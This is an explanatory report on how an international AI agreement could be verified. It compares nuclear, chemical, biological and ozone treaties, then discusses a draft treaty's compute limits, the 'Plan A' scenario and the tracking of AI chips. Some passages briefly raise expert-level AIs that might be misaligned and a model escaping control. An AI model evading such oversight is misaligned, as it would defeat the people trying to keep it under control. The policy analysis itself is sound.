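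The first team found most of the declared nuclear material, but the suspect buildings were empty, and somebody had wrecked some of them further after the American-led bombing. The Iraqis claimed to have made transformers at another site, Tarmiya, but the inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for that. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project then studied the team's photographs, along with new intelligence about a method of enriching uranium with giant magnets. Reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs as soon as the inspectors had gone.

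The second team went looking for the discs. When guards at a military camp refused it entry, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with magnets and other equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In September, inspectors seized papers describing work on a bomb, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for days, trying to get the papers back.

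Iraq had also secretly made about six grams of plutonium, partly in a facility under IAEA safeguards. That is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, and the agency did not aim to detect such small amounts. The more serious failure was that inspectors had checked Iraq's declaration but could not properly look for what it left out. Better instruments at Tuwaitha would not have revealed the work at Tarmiya. Inspectors eventually found the programme through photographs, foreign intelligence, documents and a car chase, but in 1991 they had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, which no state would grant in an ordinary treaty.

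The agency spent the next few years seeking a more acceptable version of those powers. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on much more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to places beyond its declared facilities. States can choose whether to accept it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* counts 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared.

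*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) finds that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but that in each case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. By the Stimson Center's count, five NPT members secretly tried to get nuclear weapons. Discovery did not always stop them. IAEA measurements in 1992 contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, but North Korea tested a bomb fourteen years later.

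### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The British draft covered research and provided for on-site verification. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) records that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in April 1972, forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring the weapons. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

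At the end of 1971, months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. It grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign scientists could not investigate there until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

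The West got proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government up to fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied it, even though he had let American inspectors live outside a missile factory. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to shut it down, but he left the same officers in charge. An agreement to open Russia's military laboratories to outsiders failed, and the three main ones were still off limits in 2014. Western governments did gain access to the civilian sites, by paying to convert them to ordinary research.

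Inspectors might not have prevented any of this. A government that had already decided to break the treaty would probably have refused to sign one with serious inspections, which the Soviet Union had rejected in the test-ban talks. But without inspections, the United States also had no way to show that it was complying. American intelligence had foolishly fed Moscow false reports that the United States was continuing its programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the reports did not affect the Soviet decision, but Soviet spies never found where such a programme might be.

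### Inspecting the chemical industry

Unlike the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, the convention defines a weapon partly by purpose. It bans a toxic chemical unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount consistent with that purpose. Phosgene, for example, was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A country can make it by the tonne, but companies must declare production above a certain amount, and larger plants must let inspectors in.

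Donald Mahley, an American negotiator, explained why this works in a 2001 speech, reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The main ingredients of chemical weapons can be made economically in only a limited number of plants, and these plants need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Governments could therefore require every such plant to be on a list, and a plant's absence from the list would alone be grounds for suspicion if somebody found it.

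Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets. Many governments rehearsed inspections at real plants during the talks, and industry representatives helped write the procedures. Under "managed access", a company can cover equipment, switch off screens and limit which rooms inspectors enter, provided it answers their questions in some other way. Inspectors can set their chemical analysers to compare a sample only with a library of relevant compounds, so that the analysers show whether there is a match without revealing what else the sample contains.

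The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No state has asked for one. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) adds that states hold back when the suspect has a powerful protector. It proposes that unusual patterns in monitoring data trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

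Inspectors watched eight countries destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents over 26 years. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both long after the original 2007 deadline, mostly because safe destruction was expensive and nearby residents objected to incineration. As in Iraq, the declarations were the weak point. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Less than six months after Russia announced that its stockpile was gone, attackers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent on a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

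### Why biology could not follow the same model

From 1995, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, using the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft protocol, and more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries negotiating were ready to adopt a protocol based on it, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

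Mahley argued that nobody could draw up a list of the relevant sites, because almost any biological facility of a reasonable size could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of such sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept opening, closing and moving. The draft would have covered an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of those, mostly in countries that nobody suspected. American officials had also studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information. Yet an inspector could learn a company's market size from the capacity of its tanks, or find out what a military laboratory was preparing to defend against.

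The United States had its own interests to protect, since it ran the largest biological defence programme of any country at the talks, and Mahley acknowledged that it had the most to lose. Critics replied that the protocol would at least have given Washington an agreed way to ask about places like the closed Russian laboratories. The protocol might have failed even without the American decision, because some governments wanted to abolish export controls on biotechnology as part of the deal. Still, the argument about numbers is hard to answer, because officials could keep a fairly complete list of chemical plants but had no prospect of compiling one for biological facilities.

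The states' working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) met in August 2026 with compliance and verification still on its agenda. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports some progress on a mechanism for following scientific developments, but the group had only five days of negotiation left before it must report to a conference in 2027.

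### The ozone treaty and its substitutes

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, make plastic foam, propel sprays and clean circuit boards. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to cut their production and consumption of five CFCs to half the 1986 level by 1999.

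In 1987, substitutes for CFCs existed for some uses but not others. Spray-can makers could switch to butane or a simple pump, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Electronics companies had no accepted replacement for their cleaning solvent. For refrigeration, chemists knew that HFC-134a had the right properties and contained no chlorine, but nobody made it commercially or had finished testing its toxicity. Du Pont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had shelved its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market.

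The treaty created that market. Rival chemical companies shared the cost of toxicity tests, and by the early 1990s factories were producing HFC-134a. Electronics companies moved faster than expected. Some cleaned their circuit boards with water or a solvent made from citrus peel, and others changed the soldering so the boards needed no cleaning. As panels of scientists and industry engineers reported what had become possible, governments tightened the limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

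Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later emphasised that the treaty had set deadlines for technology that did not yet exist. That was true for refrigerators and electronics, but the 1987 text demanded only a 50% cut, and engineers already knew how to achieve much of that by replacing CFCs in sprays and plugging leaks. Governments demanded complete elimination only once substitutes had begun to appear, so the political commitment and the technology advanced together.

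Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the Montreal Protocol. Members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or buy their refrigerators and air conditioners. Developing countries also had an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member state had joined.

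The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, and countries simply report their production and trade each year. Atmospheric measurements provided an independent check. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about fifty years, so its concentration should have been falling at a predictable rate after production stopped. In 2018 a group led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, showed that the decline had slowed since 2012 because about 13,000 extra tonnes were entering the atmosphere each year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 scientists used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions had dropped sharply by the end of that year.

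It took about six years to notice the violation and another year to locate it. The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer responds over decades. The stations did not find the source of the other half of the increase because they cover only parts of the world.

### How AI compares

An AI agreement needs something to count, and chips are the best candidate. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI requires it. The chip industry is also more concentrated than the CFC industry ever was. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Officials could probably keep a fairly complete list of the largest sites, so in this respect AI looks more like nuclear energy or chemicals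 than biology. Because the industry is so concentrated, members could also adopt something like Montreal's trade rules and refuse to supply chips to countries outside the agreement.

Nobody, however, can fix a significant quantity for AI. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1977, so the IAEA can still use 8 kg, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. If it halved every year, a compute threshold would be eight times too high three years after the signing. A deadline for detecting violations is just as hard to set. Engineers can estimate how long it takes to turn spent fuel into metal, but nobody can say with similar confidence how long an illegal training run takes to produce a decisive advantage. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want violations caught before the violator gains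 any meaningful lead, which follows the IAEA's idea of timely detection but sets no time limit.

Software is much closer to biological weapons than to nuclear or chemical ones. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the theft would not create the gap in the accounts that missing plutonium does. Inspectors could watch the last American chemical weapon being destroyed, but they could not learn from watching a model's deletion whether other copies exist. Biological weapons pose a similar problem because a biologist can regrow a stockpile from a small sample. The similarity is weaker for the largest models, because a stolen copy is of limited use without enough chips to run it.

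Civilian use also complicates inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. This overstates the difference, because the CWC also covers precursor chemicals that factories use every day. But converting a chemical plant to weapons work takes time and may leave traces. An operator can switch a data centre between jobs in minutes without rewiring it, so counting the chips would not be enough.

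The same work identifies two practical difficulties, pay and the pace of change in AI. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The CWC's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work, but AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising theirs. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than thirty years on how to verify the BWC.

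*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's individual tools rather than whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". It considers AI equivalents for 24 of them and rates how technically and politically feasible each would be. The paper starts with state evaluation, the IAEA's roughly annual judgement of a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Analysts compare what the state reports with what inspectors find and with other sources, such as news, trade data and scientific papers. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with all the other evidence.

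The study describes three tools in detail. Krawec rated a public database of AI news, research papers, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. Krawec gave a medium rating to voluntary reports by companies, for example on misuse or outside audits, and a low rating to a confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the IAEA's inventories of nuclear material. Companies already know what hardware they own, but no international body has the power to require such a list. The ratings are mostly lower for tools that need more consent. The database would help to spot inconsistencies, but it could not have found Tarmiya on its own, and the hardware list would be much more useful to a suspicious rival.

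Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying limits on AI that depends on thousands of specialised chips. With enough preparation, he expects the problems to be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. This preparation means developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The inspections in Iraq offer some support for setting up a system early. The IAEA already had trained inspectors and laboratories in 1991, and its first team was on its way to Baghdad within six weeks of the Security Council's order. The missile and chemical weapons teams had no such organisation behind them and, according to Thorne, took longer to get started.

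## What a draft agreement would restrict

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty whose main provision was a worldwide cap on the compute anyone could use to train a model. The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 goes much further, with fifteen articles that combine a cap with a register of chips, limits on research and an international body to run the system. Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the other articles restrict things that people can count or observe, and treat unauthorised work beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

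### Limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must give an international technical body access to the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission. The technical body can make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing.

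A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. States cannot stop people from using the released models, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

Leading companies already train well above 10²⁴. The *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts about 30 models above 10²⁵, starting with GPT-4. Under the draft, companies could keep selling their current models but could not train successors in the usual way. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low because they do not know where the danger starts, and because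 methods will improve before any agreement takes effect. Governments have accepted limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### What the 16-chip rule achieves

A limit on FLOP is useful only if nobody can carry out a large run unobserved. The draft therefore requires members to put every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. They would have 120 days to do this and submit a register of the chips, which they would update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Two ordinary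 servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit.

To see what such a small cluster could do, suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum at the usual precision. Sixteen of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second, so the time to reach the ban is:

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues get two years by assuming that the chips run at half their capacity and use less precise numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Three thousand chips could do the same work in about ten days. The rule thus makes a forbidden run very slow, though not impossible, for anybody who stays below the cluster limit.

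It protects the lower limits less well. At the same speed, 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²³ in six months. Someone with a publicly released model and two servers could therefore break the limit on further training in six months, without using any chips that inspectors were monitoring. A cheat could also combine small clusters, and a hundred groups of 16 chips could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. Under the draft, the linked groups would count as one large cluster that the owner must declare, but inspectors would have to discover the link.

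None of these calculations account for better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. The table applies that rate to the compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP on the day of signing.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster limit that would keep the time at five years |
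|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6 to 7 months | fewer than 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 0.6 of a chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days | 0.2 of a chip |

According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so by the fourth year a cluster limit would have to cover ordinary people's machines to keep its original effect. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these machines, and think it would be wrong to try. A few months later, the run would need less than 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not have to report it.

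The erosion could also be faster, because the threefold figure is a historical average and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI assistance has since sped up the search for better methods. Progress also sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

### Restrictions on research

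Without limits on research, the draft's limits on training would probably fail within a few years. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. Their restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. A research division in the technical body would classify this work as either controlled, in which case it could continue under monitoring, or banned. Members would have to stop banned research and could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering materials, if the work did not also make general-purpose systems more capable.

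The main precedent for restricting research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have decided the question, but the government dropped it. The boundary between restricted and permitted research would be harder to draw for AI, because a technique that helps a medical model learn from less data may help a general-purpose model just as much. Checking compliance would depend largely on interviews, auditors and informers.

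The draft restricts training new models much more tightly than using existing ones, which has recently become a weakness. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could do little to advance AI research, but warned that once models could do more, an agreement would have to control how people ran them, which would require more invasive checks. Judging by METR's assessment of Anthropic, such models now exist. The draft's training limits would allow a company to keep its current models and run thousands of copies to look for better methods. That would be illegal if the research was on the banned list, but inspectors would have to examine what the models were working on, as well as confirm that nobody was training a new one. An agreement signed now would need much stronger rules on using existing models than the 2025 draft has.

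### Who would decide, and when the limits would end

An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would control the agreement. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could join without gaining a seat. Taiwan, whose chip industry makes it indispensable, could take part without signing, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Countries that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

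The technical body would keep the registers and adjust the limits as methods improved. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This would be much quicker than amending a treaty, but it would also let the United States or China keep a threshold in place after better methods had made it far too generous.

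If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused would have five days to answer. The Council could then require more monitoring, call for sanctions or, as a last resort, recommend targeted cyber or military action. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. MIRI's summary describes a gradual route:

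1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking its own chips and research, and work begins on methods of checking.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems, and give each other advance notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test the checks together.
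4. They sign the agreement and bring in other countries.

The limits have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Their other conditions are broad agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but would rather prepare for a longer one and end it early.

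### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a rival design, called Plan A, as a story. The forecasting group released it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

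The two countries begin by declaring their computing hardware and pausing all new training. After long negotiations, they let companies resume under a rule called Total Research Transparency. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that companies must publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models. The models' weights stay secret, because a hidden project could use a public model to speed up its own research, and terrorists could remove its safeguards. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to publish a dangerous new training method, whereas under Plan A everybody would learn of it and governments could then agree not to use it. The summary also predicts that companies would put less effort into finding improvements, because competitors could quickly copy them.

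Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Existing companies train stronger models in monitored data centres, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies stop at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment in data centres that guards and other AIs watch closely. Governments let development restart once they are very confident that they can trust the results. In the story this happens around 2040, but Alexander would wait until 2100 if the research took that long.

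Plan A has no central authority like the Executive Council. Each country keeps its own regulators, who can see the other side's research and bargain until their rules match. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario gives almost no detail on how governments would decide which uses of compute to permit. This is a serious gap, because governments would have to make a new decision each time the ceiling rises. Under the MIRI draft, the existing limits stay in force if the United States and China disagree, but Plan A has no equally clear default. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, similarly asks who would set the capability thresholds and who would gain from them.

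The scenario's timetable also looks too late. Governments hold back algorithmic progress only from about 2030, but the same group forecast in November that AI good enough to replace the best research teams would probably arrive in 2027.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large undeclared clusters, and research that makes general AI more capable | All new training at first, then any model above a rising ceiling on capability |
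| Chip supply | Production continues under monitoring, and the Council may cap it | Production grows rapidly, for use in monitored data centres |
| New training methods | Secret, controlled or banned | Public, but governments may forbid their use |
| How long | No fixed term, perhaps decades | About ten years in the scenario, longer if necessary |
| Who decides | The United States and China by consensus, with a technical body | National regulators who coordinate, by a procedure the plan leaves vague |
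| What ends it | A proven record in alignment, wide expert agreement and controls on misuse | Very high confidence in alignment, reached with the help of expert-level AI |

### A halt or a managed slowdown

The AI Futures Project calls a long halt "Plan S", and one of its members wrote in the online discussion of the scenario that Plan S might be better than Plan A. According to the scenario, the choice depends on how long an agreement would last and on whether stronger AI would help with safety more than it would add to the danger. Supporters of the two plans disagree on both questions.

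Those who prefer a slowdown to a halt expect any agreement to be fragile. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or badly weakening within ten years. If a halt collapsed, researchers would have spent the time studying models much weaker than those they then had to control. For example, safety research done before the invention of the transformer might have been little use afterwards. Alexander adds that a rival might hide a small share of its chips and catch up in a little over a decade, and that a war or pandemic could occur during the halt that more advanced AI might have prevented.

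The history of arms control gives only limited support to the 50% estimate. New START expired after 15 years and the INF Treaty collapsed after about three decades, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted 56 years. An AI agreement would probably be under more strain than any of these treaties, since the rewards for leaving might be greater.

*Five counterintuitive insights* also argues that a shared slowdown lets companies choose safer designs that would put them behind in a race. For instance, they could agree to use only models that write out their reasoning in readable text, and make up for the lost efficiency with more chips. The essay puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-run Plan A, 50% with ten years of crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These figures are the judgement of one author, who helped write Plan A. The first two also compare a well-managed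 slowdown with crudely applied limits, so much of the difference between them may come from the quality of the government.

Supporters of a halt doubt that governments would manage Plan A so well, because regulators would have to judge repeatedly, for many companies, whether a somewhat stronger model was still safe. A ban on training new models is a much simpler rule and easier to check, as the INF Treaty's total ban was. Scher and colleagues also reject handing alignment research to expert-level AIs, which might not be aligned themselves or might not be clever enough to solve the problem. Stronger AIs would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. If no one can tell in advance which model will be the first to escape control, stopping early is the more cautious choice.

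Plan A's critics also worry about the chips that would accumulate during the slowdown. Forethought, a research group, calls them "dry tinder". According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about five times faster. If the agreement failed in 2033, after two such increases, the cycle would run about 25 times faster than in 2030. If it failed in 2040, after four, the cycle would run about 600 times faster, and a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take less than a day. Companies would also have a list of published but forbidden algorithms that they could start using immediately.

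Those multipliers are rough, but their direction is hard to dispute. Plan A accepts it but argues that progress from algorithms is worse, because an algorithm can leak to a hidden project, while guards can protect a data centre. It also proposes building America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, within easy reach of the rival, so that each owner would destroy its chips rather than let the other side seize them. Forethought doubts that governments would destroy such valuable property. If they wouldn't, the plan would be less able to deter cheating.

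The MIRI draft lets factories keep making chips, although the Council could limit annual production to prevent a build-up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping chips at all would shorten the time a country needs to build superintelligence after breaking the agreement. If members dismantled both the chips and the factories, that time might be a decade or more, but they would lose the services that existing models provide.

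Forethought leans towards starting instead with a freeze on the number of chips, while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but would find it very hard to make owners destroy existing chips. A participant in the discussion of Plan A proposed something similar, and thought that tight limits on chip supply alone might gain 15 to 30 years. But improving software would weaken the 16-chip rule, as the first table shows, and help anyone with a hidden cluster. Forethought suggests reducing this danger with better secrecy and with methods that work only on very large numbers of chips. It is unsure which approach is safer.

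In practice, Plan A and Plan S differ less at the start than later on. Plan A begins with a pause in all new training. The versions of Plan S that its authors prefer also expect development to resume, after the world has had several years to plan. Under either plan, the United States and China would first have to declare their chips and stop new frontier training, and could wait until they had done so to debate restarting.

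## Counting and locating AI chips

Under either a halt or a managed slowdown, each state has to know how many AI chips its rival owns and where they are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory divide this work into three problems: sending every new chip to a monitored site, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) The researchers sorted the policies in eight proposals under these headings and found that most attention had gone to chips already under monitoring. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, which would leave inspectors watching only the chips that owners choose to show them.

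### From the factory to the scrapyard

Production of an advanced AI chip begins when one of ASML's lithography machines uses light to print a pattern on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. A fabrication plant, or fab, usually one of TSMC's, turns the wafer into processors. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce all of this memory. TSMC also dominates the packaging, and no rival yet matches its scale or its proportion of working chips.

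Each of these steps gives inspectors a number to compare with the next. The lithography machines limit how many wafers a fab can print, the wafers limit how many processors it can make, and each finished chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks. To hide part of its output, a manufacturer would have to make all these records agree. After packaging, every chip can carry a serial number, and the accounts start to resemble the IAEA's accounts for nuclear material:

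chips unaccounted for = chips packaged − chips at monitored sites − chips in transit or storage − chips destroyed under observation

Chips come in whole numbers, so here, unlike at a plutonium plant, the answer should be zero.

Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. A handful of plants supply thousands of buyers through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and a chip can drop out of the records at each resale. The manufacturer knows the first buyer, and the carrier knows where the crate went. An inspector present at installation can match the serial numbers against both companies' records. Disposal needs the same care, because a chip written off as broken may still work.

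Koopmanschap and Barten think that with today's supply chain this kind of tracking would be enough to control new chips. Governments would follow each chip from the fab to a monitored site, normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and close any fab they could not track. There are so few fabs that governments could stop production if they had to. States would then need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of an agreement, because nobody could add to a hidden stock later. Their purely technical analysis leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes that might block such a system.

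China is the main complication, because Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures them, and foreign inspectors could not count them without Beijing's consent. Their output is small so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that Huawei will produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, puts Huawei's capacity at 200,000 chips a year and says that China gets over 90% of its AI compute from the West. Both sources argue for export controls, partly on the grounds that China depends on foreign chips.

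Huawei's share of chip production can matter a great deal for verification, even though it hardly matters to Nvidia. If governments tracked every new chip except Huawei's, they would probably miss more than 1.5% of new capacity, based on figures for 2025 and 2026. Plan A expects 1.5% of existing chips to stay hidden. If China's chip industry grew, the United States and its allies could also no longer cut off a violator's supply by themselves. Secret fabs are a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that an advanced fab is too large and complex for anyone to build covertly today. As dangerous AI comes to need less compute, simpler fabs may be enough, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

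### Registers, counts and signals from the chip

The search for existing chips starts with declarations. Owners list the type, serial number and location of each chip, and governments exchange the lists. This could start now, because a register requires no new technology. But the register contains only the chips that owners declare, the same weakness the IAEA discovered in Iraq, so inspectors would have to compare it with the sales records of Nvidia and other suppliers.

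Public information gives some idea of how far this comparison could go. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents (78%) to the companies that owned them, but had located the data centres for only 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier census of more than 500 systems, estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

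It is much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Governments should do better than these researchers, because they can order companies to open their records and because the researchers searched only for large, visible sites. The other 4.5 million H100-equivalents are harder to trace. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten think more tracing would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total.

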